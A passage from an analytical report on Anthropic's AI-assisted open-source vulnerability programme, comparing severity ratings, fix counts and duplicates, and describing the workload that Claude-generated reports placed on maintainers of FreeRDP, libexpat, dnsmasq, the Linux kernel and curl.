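| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88% of cases. However, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others to high. If critical and high count as one group, the firms agreed with Claude 96% of the time.

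That is far better than the 62.4% in May, but the two figures cover different findings. The May figure includes bugs that reviewers rejected or downgraded. The November table includes only bugs in the ledger, meaning those that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Since Anthropic reports the most serious bugs first, a bug that a firm downgraded to low severity was less likely to be in the ledger.

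Maintainers agreed with Claude much less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among ledger findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it assigns a rating. It adds that the firms take this context into account, but their ratings were much closer to Claude's. The comparisons use different sets of bugs, so the gap may partly reflect which projects publish ratings. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about the "high-severity" label on the February findings.

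The published evidence for a severity rating can also be limited. The GDAL card describes a file that made the program exit with an error, but no tool reported what had gone wrong. In its analysis, Anthropic says it could not tell from the log which function had failed, or whether the program had read or written the wrong memory. The outside firm still rated the bug "high", but it may have had information that isn't on the card.

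### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629

On 9 November, VulnCheck published Garrity's critical review of the programme, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities among 37,966 findings and called this "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date.

Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 is the dashboard's total for "patched upstream". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. The gap has existed since the ledger opened, and it has grown:

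| Date of Anthropic's figures | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 97 | 27 | 70 |
| Late August | 421 | 202 | 219 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 | 412 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that it marks an entry as fixed only when it reveals the bug. Its 2026 policy called for waiting 45 days after a patch, so a recently patched bug could still have the status "disclosed".

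That delay can't explain the whole gap. Garrity saw the 421 figure for patches no later than 8 September, 55 days before the November update. If Anthropic had marked each of those bugs as fixed after 45 days, the ledger would have listed at least 421 fixed bugs by that update, but at least 204 were missing. Anthropic may have made exceptions for some projects, or it may have been slow to update the ledger, which Garrity says receives infrequent bulk updates.

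The total of 629 is therefore the better estimate of how many bugs maintainers had fixed, but outsiders can verify less of it because they can't match a patch to a finding while Anthropic is hiding the project's name. They have a similar problem with security advisories. By November, projects and other authorities had issued 733 identifiers for ledger findings (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories), with some bugs having both. Anthropic's public list contained about 95 of the CVEs, and the company says the others either belong to bugs whose windows are still open or await publication.

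VulnCheck's denominator makes the result look worse too. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although Anthropic has not named the project for most of them.

Garrity's separate list of CVEs is more encouraging. It had grown since April to 442 records that he could link to Anthropic through the ledger and other sources, such as advisories and Linux code changes. Projects usually publish a CVE when they release a fix, so many of these bugs had probably been fixed. He still considered the total small, at about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, and he found evidence that attackers had exploited the bugs in only two cases.

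Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review by promoting its products. He also has a commercial interest, since his company runs a rival AI bug-finding service.

### Duplicates and slow fixes

In November, the ledger's entries fell into five groups, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

| Status | Entries |
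|---|---|
| Reported, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck emphasized the number of duplicates, which had risen from two in September. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic held on to findings, the more likely others were to find and fix the same bugs first, and he took the increase as proof.

But Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that matches another of its own. When a finding matches a bug someone else already knew about, Anthropic may withdraw it instead. The 1,654 duplicates therefore mostly show that Claude found the same flaws repeatedly and that Anthropic failed to notice. The September figure isn't a fair baseline either, because EconoTimes found that Anthropic had labelled those two entries "merged".

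The bugs that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's concern. He had counted 18 by September, though maintainers may have fixed some by chance during other work.

Duplicates are still a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic had already sent many of them out as reports. Anthropic said on 8 October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for findings in bulk, Poireault writes. On 2 November the dashboard listed only 3,225, and Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates. If the reports removed from the count were those duplicates, about a third of the unchecked reports described a bug that Anthropic had also listed separately.

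VulnCheck also questions how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Most of the duplicates probably didn't affect the rate, which covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed. Not all withdrawals are mistakes, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry whenever it edits the underlying file, since the edited version needs a new hash. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 419 withdrawals were edits and how many were false alarms.

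VulnCheck's criticism of the pace of fixes is better supported. VulnCheck counts only 15 new fixes between September and November, whereas the dashboard's total rose by 208. But reported findings grew by about 2,800 over the same period, so the patched share fell from about 18% in late August to 12% in November.

In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported:

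- Most reports were still early in their 90-day window.
- Some projects fixed bugs without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic had to look for those patches itself, using Claude.
- The reports were adding to the work of an "already-overloaded" security system.

The first reason made sense in May but can't explain the older reports that remained unfixed in November. The second probably still leads to some undercounting, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much. With the third, Anthropic admits that fixing bugs takes more human time than was available.

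Anthropic also wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched bugs, so at that early date it left out all the slow cases. If one maintainer fixes a bug in two weeks and nine others haven't started, the average is still two weeks.

Checking reports more thoroughly might raise the share that maintainers fix. Cornelißen's company reported 120 findings to 15 projects and says 80% now have fixes. It checks each finding before contacting a maintainer and includes reproducible evidence in its reports. The figures are the company's own and cover far fewer projects, so they don't show that Anthropic could achieve the same result with thousands of reports.

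### Looking for the February findings in the totals

The May totals should not include the February findings. Anthropic said in May that the statistics covered bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview. It had begun using an early version of that model in February 2026. By November, the dashboard covered bugs found since 1 November 2025 by "Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models". The February findings could fit that description, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it added them.

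A reader could start by filtering the ledger for discovery dates up to 5 February 2026, when Anthropic announced the 500. The results would be incomplete because Anthropic shows a discovery date only after reporting the finding. It also hides the date of any finding that it withdraws or marks as a duplicate before revealing it. The discovery date can also be the day somebody logged the bug rather than the day Claude found it.

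The filter would also include bugs that other models found. Anthropic credits each published card to a model, and it credits the GDAL card to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so not every finding in the ledger came from Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6.

Those credits could in principle show which model found each bug, but the one for the CGIF bug conflicts with Anthropic's February post. Anthropic credits the bug to Mythos Preview, but it also dates the discovery about six weeks before it says it began searching open-source software with that model. Either the credit or one of the dates must be wrong.

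Outside records don't always name the model that found a bug. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with the low-severity OpenSC overflow that the company reported later, but VulnCheck's *OpenSC &lt; 0.27.0 Buffer Overrun in do_key_value() via profile.c* credits only "Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic".

The ledger also appears to leave out some of the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found. Mozilla published CVEs for the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities the model found on 24 February, but none of them was in Anthropic's public list of CVEs in November. Anthropic could have left out February findings in other projects too.

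The public figures are therefore not enough to work out how many of the 500 vulnerabilities were reported, how many reports maintainers rejected, or how many vulnerabilities are still unfixed. At least three have fixes, which Anthropic named. The figures are consistent with maintainers having fixed all 500, or very few beyond those three.

Anthropic could settle much of this by marking the February findings in the ledger. The project names would stay hidden until each disclosure window closed.

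## What the reports asked of volunteer maintainers

Anthropic's totals count patches, but writing a patch is only part of a maintainer's work after a valid report arrives. Much of the rest requires knowing the project well, so a reporter can't easily do it for them. Maintainers have said almost nothing in public about the February findings. Most of their public accounts date from the spring and summer of 2026, when most of the bugs Anthropic reported had been found by Claude Mythos Preview.

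### The work behind one fix

FreeRDP is free software for controlling one computer from another. On 30 April 2026 its maintainers received a report of a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the clipboard-sharing code. A program that connects to a FreeRDP server sends a description of its clipboard features and states the description's length. The server didn't check that length, so if the program gave a length of one byte, the server reserved one byte of memory and then wrote 12 bytes.

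The security firm Trail of Bits checked the finding, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H97FY6C8 · freerdp* includes its full report. The firm sent instructions for building FreeRDP with memory checks switched on, a short program that triggered the crash, the expected output and a link to a suggested fix. The maintainers acknowledged the report the same day and released a patch a week later.

Even a report this thorough shortens some steps much more than others:

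| Step | What a good report supplies | What the maintainer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | A test program and build instructions | Run them, and confirm that an attacker's input can reach the faulty code |
| Judge the severity | A suggested rating | Work out how people use the feature |
| Check for duplicates | Very little, since reporters can't see the private inbox | Compare the report with open reports and recent changes |
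| Write the fix | A candidate patch | Review it, and rewrite it if it misses the cause |
| Test the fix | An input that should no longer crash the program | Make sure that normal uses still work, and add a permanent test |
| Port the fix to older versions | Usually nothing | Adapt it to each supported version, where the code may differ |
| Request an identifier | Most of the technical details | File the request and correct any errors in the record |
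| Write the advisory and release | A draft description | Establish which versions are affected and prepare the release |

Trail of Bits' test program called the faulty function directly instead of connecting to a server. This proved that the function was broken, but the maintainers still needed to confirm that a real connection could trigger the crash.

Rating severity also took judgement. Claude rated this flaw and two other FreeRDP flaws critical. Trail of Bits rated this one high and lowered another to medium, as Anthropic's *ANT-2026-HN9XZXJ9 · freerdp* records. The firm first rated the third high and later changed its rating to critical, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ · freerdp/freerdp*.

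FreeRDP 3.26 apparently fixed all three bugs. Linuxiac's *FreeRDP 3.26 Released with CVE Fixes and Android Client Overhaul* reports that the three high-priority flaws fixed in that version had no CVE numbers when the project announced the release. Anthropic's public list now gives four CVE numbers for the three bugs.

A maintainer may also have to ask for corrections to a vulnerability record that someone else wrote. In *Expat 2.8.1 released, CVE-2026-45186 and CVSS unreliability*, Pipping objected to a severity score of 2.9 for a flaw in the XML library libexpat. He thought 5.3 to 7.5 was more realistic and asked MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, to change the score.

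Porting a fix to older versions can continue after all the other steps are finished. Debian still lists its older FreeRDP 2 package as vulnerable to CVE-2026-73242, one of the flaws Claude found. FreeRDP's developers now work on version 3, so someone has to adapt the fix to the version 2 code.

### One report to libexpat

On 28 May, Trail of Bits told libexpat's maintainers about a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The maintainers had a patch by 19 June, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*. Sebastian Pipping, the maintainer who announces libexpat's releases, published the fixed version on 25 June, 28 days after the report.

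An XML document can use nested brackets to declare which elements may appear inside others. libexpat tracks the nesting in arrays that grow as the brackets get deeper. If the document loads an external file, libexpat starts a second parser that shares one of these arrays with the first. The second parser could resize the shared array without updating the first, which could then write past the array's end.

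Claude found a real crash in libexpat but seems to have attributed it to the wrong array, one that stores one byte per level of nesting. The fix instead changed how libexpat tracks the size of an array of four-byte integers, and the crash log shows a four-byte write. Somebody at Trail of Bits or libexpat therefore had to trace the cause again. A patch based on Claude's explanation could have left the fault in place.

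The maintainers had help. *Expat 2.8.2 released, fixes 13 vulnerabilities* (Pipping, 2026) credits the report and the fix to Alessandro Gario (Trail of Bits), Anthropic and Matthew Fernandez. The fix came with a permanent test that reproduces the nested brackets. The maintainer rated the flaw medium severity, whereas Claude and Trail of Bits had rated it high.

This was only one of the 13 vulnerabilities that the release fixed. Kartik Kenchi and Pipping found and fixed nine of them, and other people reported the remaining three. The project had also entered 2026 with a backlog. In his March announcement, *Expat 2.7.5 released, includes security fixes*, Pipping pointed readers to three known security issues that nobody had fixed yet.

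By the June release, libexpat had followed curl in declaring a "security vacation" and was refusing new vulnerability reports until 1 August. Anthropic's single published finding can't explain that decision. The break lasted at least 37 days, so under Anthropic's 2027 policy the deadline for a serious flaw could pass before the project agreed to read the report.

### The wider rise in reports

Most of the new work that maintainers describe came from sources other than Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That count covers all software and everyone who reported vulnerabilities, including companies that used AI on their own products.

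FreeRDP's maintainers were already busy fixing reported vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview's findings reached them. FreeRDP's *3.20.1 release* (2026), on 14 January, fixed nine vulnerabilities that one outside reporter had helped uncover, and its *3.21.0 release* (2026) fixed eight more from the same person five days later. Those 17 flaws outnumber the 11 FreeRDP findings for which Anthropic had published a CVE or GitHub advisory by November, though other Anthropic findings may still be private. FreeRDP's maintainers don't appear to have commented publicly on Anthropic's reports.

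Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, fixed 43 vulnerabilities in one release on 3 May. The security company Aviatrix attributes the number to a surge in AI-assisted reports but doesn't name the reporters. Anthropic's public lists include seven Wireshark flaws, none rated above medium, so they make up at most a sixth of those fixes. Gerald Combs, who leads Wireshark, described how AI-assisted reports had affected the project in a July talk. In the abstract, Wireshark (2026) says only that the project "wasn't spared" and that the talk would cover its defences.

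AI-assisted reports have improved, but they still take time to read. In a July discussion on the oss-security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), Collin Funk complained that many are needlessly long and exaggerate how dangerous a bug is. Another participant agreed but noted that the share of worthless reports was falling. A report that exaggerates a real bug takes longer to handle than an obviously false one, because a maintainer has to assess the bug properly instead of just deleting the report.

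### Duplicates at dnsmasq and the Linux kernel

On 11 May 2026, CERT/CC published six serious vulnerabilities in dnsmasq, which provides network services for home routers and small networks. Its maintainer, Simon Kelley, had spent much of the previous two months sorting through bug reports and removing duplicates ("so many duplicates!"), he wrote in a message reproduced in *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation* (Coopersmith, 2026).

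Anthropic's public list includes two of the six flaws, CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892, but CERT/CC credits both to other people. It credits two people with CVE-2026-4892, so at least three parties, including Anthropic, seem to have found that flaw. Kelley blamed AI-generated reports in general and did not mention Anthropic.

A maintainer has to understand a duplicate report well enough to recognise it, even though it doesn't need a second patch. Each extra reporter may also expect a reply, credit and a say in the publication date.

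Kelley changed his process in response. He kept some flaws secret so that companies shipping dnsmasq could prepare, and fixed others in public immediately. He reasoned that attackers could find the same bugs that so many well-meaning people had found, which made long periods of secrecy seem "kind of pointless". He also said that coordinating secrecy and porting fixes took a huge effort. He planned to put his time into making new versions as bug-free as possible.

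The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has far more developers to call on, many of them employed by companies, but its security team still had to recruit more maintainers to handle the reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps run the team's mailing list, wrote that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by spring 2026. He said that most were now correct, but that every day different people were sending in duplicate reports of the same bugs.

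Anthropic sent few of the kernel reports that outsiders can identify. Carlini had found five kernel vulnerabilities with Claude Code by April, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic's public list included two Linux flaws by November. Other reporters may well have used Claude, but Anthropic could not control whether they checked their findings before reporting them.

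In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He pointed bug reporters to rules that treat AI-found bugs as public from the start, because other people have probably found them too. According to Tom's Hardware, reporters must send these bugs directly to the relevant maintainers, in short plain-text messages with a verified way to reproduce the problem. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes him asking reporters to "create a patch too".

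According to the kernel's new guidance, most reports to the security team described ordinary bugs. This fits with Tarreau's remark that most were correct, because a report can describe a real bug but wrongly call it a security flaw. Tarreau proposed wording in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* (2026) to help reporters tell the difference. Publishing reports immediately saves the security team work but lets attackers read about a real flaw before a fix exists.

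### FFmpeg's two reactions

FFmpeg is a library for processing audio and video, and volunteers write most of it. In November 2025 its developers publicly told Google to fund the project or stop sending it bugs. Google's AI had found a flaw in code for decoding a 1995 video game. The developers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop", according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*.

Five months later, FFmpeg thanked Anthropic, which had sent code to fix a 16-year-old vulnerability that Mythos Preview had found in the project. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's official account wrote, "there are real patches they sent". When somebody asked why the developers weren't angry about sloppy AI contributions, the account replied that the patches "appear to be written by humans."

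The comparison suggests that maintainers care more about getting a usable patch than about whether a machine found the bug. The evidence is weak, since the two flaws were different and FFmpeg's praise came the day after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic later published further FFmpeg findings from Mythos Preview, including an overflow in the decoder for the little-used Dirac video format (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*) and another in the decoder for FastAudio (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*). FFmpeg had objected when Google reported bugs in obscure formats.

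### Requests to slow down

In its progress report of 22 May 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its vulnerability reports were straining some projects. Several maintainers had told the company that they were "severely capacity constrained". Some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic did not name these maintainers or say how many there were.

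Anthropic didn't say whether it had agreed to slow down for the maintainers who asked. It described its existing pace as "relatively slow" and announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that would help maintainers process and triage reports. By November, it had reported more than three times as many findings as it had by May. Many went to new projects, so Anthropic could still have slowed down for the maintainers who asked. Its later promise to agree on a pace before sending a large batch addresses their complaint more directly.

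Slower reporting can leave users exposed for longer. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws waiting to be reported, and someone else could find any of them. But sending a report to a maintainer who has no time to read it doesn't protect anyone, and it may delay work on a more serious flaw.

Other maintainers wanted more reports and had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by May. Mythos Preview rated 175 of them (16%) as high or critical severity, so most were less urgent.

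### Why the average hides the load

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. Projects that accept unchecked findings in bulk can receive far more. In a hypothetical split, if 60 projects received all 3,225 of the findings that Anthropic sent directly and the other 620 shared the remaining 1,862, the 60 would have about 54 reports each and the others about three.

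The few findings Anthropic has made public are also spread unevenly across projects. Its lists of CVEs and GitHub advisories include 12 findings each for wolfSSL and the office suite LibreOffice, 11 for FreeRDP, two for dnsmasq and one for libexpat. These lists depend on which bugs projects have fixed and published, so they can't show which project received the most reports.

The average also doesn't show how many people share the work or how quickly the reports arrive. Seven reports in a year may be routine for a company, but seven in a week could take up all of a volunteer's free time for months. Anthropic could publish the median and largest number of reports per project without naming the projects.

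### Patches, credits and donations

Anthropic provides candidate patches and offers eligible maintainers free access to Claude. Both can save programming time, but volunteers still have to find time to review the result.

When it launched Project Glasswing in April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. CSO Online's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these sums without naming the recipients. The credits pay for running Claude, so only the $4 million could pay people to maintain software.

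A month earlier, the Linux Foundation had announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers triage and fix the new reports, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). The Council doesn't break down the total by donor. Anthropic's share may overlap with its $4 million, so adding the two could count some money twice.

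If the whole $12.5 million were split evenly among the 680 projects Anthropic had contacted by November, each would receive about $18,400. That might pay a professional developer for a couple of months. But the money also has to cover other projects and other companies' reports.

### Who should pay for the fixing

FFmpeg's demand to Google illustrates the argument for charging whoever sends the reports. AI makes it easy for a large company to find bugs, but volunteers have to spend their own time on each one. The company decides how many reports to send, so if it contributes nothing to the fixes, it has little reason to hold back the trivial ones. It may also gain publicity from a high count. The Atlantic Council warns AI companies against using open-source projects as test beds and using the flaws they find as leverage to win business customers.

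The best reply is that the reporter didn't create the flaw, which attackers could already find, and that a checked private report gives the project skilled work for free. If researchers had to pay for every fix, some would stop looking or keep quiet about what they found, leaving users less safe. Google's security team also argues that its deadlines speed up fixes and make developers more accountable, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*.

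A third possibility is to charge the companies that build products on open-source code. Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CSO Online that organisations operating at massive scale depend on small teams and volunteers, "often people with day jobs". David Shipley, who runs Beauceron Security, wanted software companies to be legally liable for their products. Liability could push companies to fund the code they rely on, but a law that also covered unpaid maintainers would probably drive many of them away.

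Anthropic would owe something on either theory, because it sends the reports and says that the projects it scanned underpin much of its own infrastructure. In May it said that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the findings it had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the customers' faster pace largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code.

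More money wouldn't remove the bottleneck immediately, because a project can't let just anyone triage its reports. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains open-source software, argues that outside researchers can't contribute much to triage unless the project already trusts them. A maintainer quoted in the discussion archived by Openwall similarly said their community needed more people to take on "boring day-to-day" maintenance, so that experienced members had time for security reports. The maintainer saw no need for consultants to tell the community what to fix.

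Paying experienced maintainers directly can also free their time. Pipping later received funding from the City of Munich's Open Source Sabbatical to focus on libexpat. After the first month, he reported four more security fixes and a broader set of automated tests in *Expat 2.8.4 released, fixes 4 vulnerabilities*. He was hoping for another five months.

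## curl and the reports sent without human review

In February 2026, Carlini and colleagues said they were checking their findings extensively because false reports already burdened open-source developers. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers reports no person has reviewed.

Projects have to sign up for the service. The curl project, which had closed its bug bounty in January because of bad reports, signed up. In November its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published the project's verdicts on the 45 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported through the service.

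### Why Anthropic offered unreviewed reports

Anthropic had too few people to check what its models found. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that the models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and that it had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic still sends reviewed reports to other projects. *OSS Scanner*, its guide to the service, describes the unreviewed reports as an optional fast track. Some maintainers had already asked for raw findings, as Mozilla did for Firefox, and the service makes that arrangement permanent.

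To enroll a project, a core maintainer submits a pull request with the location of its code, a contact address and a Dockerfile, which is a script that installs what the project needs and builds it. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that nine projects were enrolled two days after the launch, including Bitcoin Core, the package manager Homebrew and Mozilla's encryption library NSS.

Anthropic decides on each application individually. It favours established projects that many others depend on or that process data from strangers, and it usually turns away new projects and modified copies of existing ones. It also says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity flaws.

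Cornelißen puts PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl in that group and objects that the service helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time to check its flaws. But sending those two people dozens of unchecked reports would probably be worse. The objection is stronger as a complaint about how slowly Anthropic reviews findings for the other projects.

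An enrolled project receives a bundle of reports by email after its first scan. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a proposed patch or identify the change that introduced the flaw. AI agents check the findings before Anthropic sends them. Later scans look for new flaws and older ones the first scan missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

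These findings have no publication deadline. If Anthropic later validates one, a 90-day window may begin when it tells the maintainer. Anthropic set this rule before it announced its 30- and 45-day windows in November, so a finding it validates in 2027 may get less than 90 days.

It would be unfair to the maintainer to set a deadline for a report that might be false. But as Cornelißen points out, without a deadline, a report of a serious flaw could sit unread for years while the software's users know nothing about it.

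The service's agreement makes maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before changing any code. It warns that a proposed patch may be incomplete or break something. Maintainers must also keep each report confidential until they fix the flaw. The agreement limits Anthropic's total liability to $1,000.

### The pilot and the first maintainers' accounts

Anthropic had the penetration testers who normally check its reports assess 97 findings across 48 projects from an early version of the scanner.

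- 85 findings (88%) met Anthropic's usual standard for a report to a maintainer.
- 11 (11%) were real, but duplicated known issues or other findings.
- One (1%) was false.

The sample contained only high- and critical-severity findings, so it doesn't show how often less serious findings are correct. The testers also worked on Anthropic's behalf, and a project's own developers might have judged the findings differently. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner's reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

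Maintainers who had seen the reports early were mostly positive. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's, including the raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because they let an engineer verify the flaw immediately.

Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that all but two of the 74 reports his project received were valid (97%) and that five became CVEs (7%). Some of the other reports may have received CVEs later, or described flaws that wolfSSL fixed without one. Even so, a project could judge almost every report valid and still find few vulnerabilities worth announcing.

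In a comment for the launch, Stenberg also said the scanner had found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years. He said this before curl enrolled, so the finding must have come from an earlier scan.

It may have been CVE-2026-92392. On 7 October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would publish its next release early because of this flaw, which the project had rated high. curl had published only two other CVEs with that rating since 2021.

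### How curl handles minor vulnerabilities

By the time curl joined OSS Scanner, it had stopped handling most vulnerability reports in private. Stenberg wrote in his 24 October newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), that the project was receiving about ten new reports a day and that he had spent most of a week sorting through them.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues. It keeps only high- and critical-severity reports private, on the HackerOne platform. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the project could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. Coordinated disclosure, once the normal procedure, therefore now covers only a small share of curl's reports.

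Stenberg presented the change as a way to survive, since all the key maintainers were overloaded. He hoped more people would share the work, though he did not expect each report to take less of it. Outsiders can help assess a report, work out which versions have the flaw and review the fix.

Public review of the fix could save curl a second round of reports. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Stenberg would prefer them to do this before the release.

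The drawback is that attackers can read the issues too. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl discusses a flaw and merges the fix in public, but doesn't publish the details in the CVE database until it releases the fixed version, perhaps several weeks later. Until then, an attacker who follows curl's issue tracker knows more about the flaw than a company that relies on CVE alerts.

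Stenberg accepted this risk because flaws rated below high are "not terrible". The curl project defines a low-severity flaw as one that is truly hard or unlikely to exploit. The argument is weaker for medium-severity flaws, which can involve more widely used features. Somebody could also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem.

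The security writer Josh Bressers called the change a great idea in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026) and wanted other projects to adopt something similar, because they were "drowning in vulnerability reports".

curl also considered dismissing low-severity vulnerabilities altogether. It decided against this because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to give a genuine vulnerability a number, another organisation can assign one, and curl has to deal with it anyway. The project has instead gradually raised its threshold for "low", so it now treats more of the unlikely or far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

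### Forty-five reports in one email

On 5 November, curl received an automated email from OSS Scanner with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. The bundle also contained 23 findings that Anthropic classed as ordinary bugs. The curl project had not yet analysed these 23 when Stenberg described the results on 18 November in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

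In late October, curl had received about forty-five reports over four or five days, but these forty-five arrived all at once. They also came by email, which curl's policy rules out for vulnerability reports because the project loses track of them.

Stenberg therefore turned the bundle into 45 separate GitHub issues, using some scripts and a lot of manual work. He spread this over several days to make it easier on the other maintainers. Each issue started with a label showing that curl still had to assess it, and anyone could comment.

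This seems to conflict with OSS Scanner's rule that maintainers keep reports confidential until they fix the flaw. Stenberg doesn't mention an exception. If Anthropic enforced the rule, curl would have to handle even trivial findings in private, which it had just stopped doing.

The maintainers reached an initial verdict on every report within 13 days:

| curl's verdict | Reports | Share of the 45 |
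|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The five confirmed vulnerabilities included the one that Anthropic had rated medium, which curl lowered to low.

The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

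Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the service uses. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised scans by its strongest models, including Claude Mythos. The 45 reports therefore cannot count as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that produced the February findings.

### The difference between a real bug and a real vulnerability

Each of the 45 reports claimed that curl's code did something wrong and that this put somebody's security at risk. Of these, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. The other 36 identified bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

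Two invented examples show how the claims can come apart. Both involve libcurl, the library that other programs use to transfer data.

- A malicious server sends a reply that makes libcurl write past the end of a buffer. Any program that connects to the server is at risk, and the attacker controls the reply. This is a vulnerability.
- libcurl crashes when a program sets three options that make no sense together. The program's developer chooses the options, so an attacker can't set them, and the developer would notice the crash the first time the program ran. This is a bug.

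A test program can reproduce either crash, which shows that the bug is real, but someone who knows how people use libcurl has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it. The crash test that Carlini used for the February findings has the same limit.

The second example resembles many of the reports curl now receives. Stenberg wrote that AI models come up with strange sequences of function calls or combinations of options, and that some of these fail every time, so any developer who tried them would notice the problem immediately. libcurl has so many options that a model could keep finding such cases almost indefinitely.

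When a bug is labeled a vulnerability, the maintainers have to give it a CVE number and write an advisory, and companies and Linux distributions that ship curl then have to decide whether to update. If curl had accepted the label for all 36 ordinary bugs, it would have had to write 36 more advisories, compared with 22 vulnerabilities fixed in its entire October release.

The distinction also affects how to read the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which counts real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By that standard, many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might count too, and the scanner's rate for curl could be as high as 91%.

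### How much curl's higher threshold matters

curl's decision to raise the bar for "low" reduced the 11% figure but had no effect on the 91%. Under the old threshold, the maintainers would have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't say how many.

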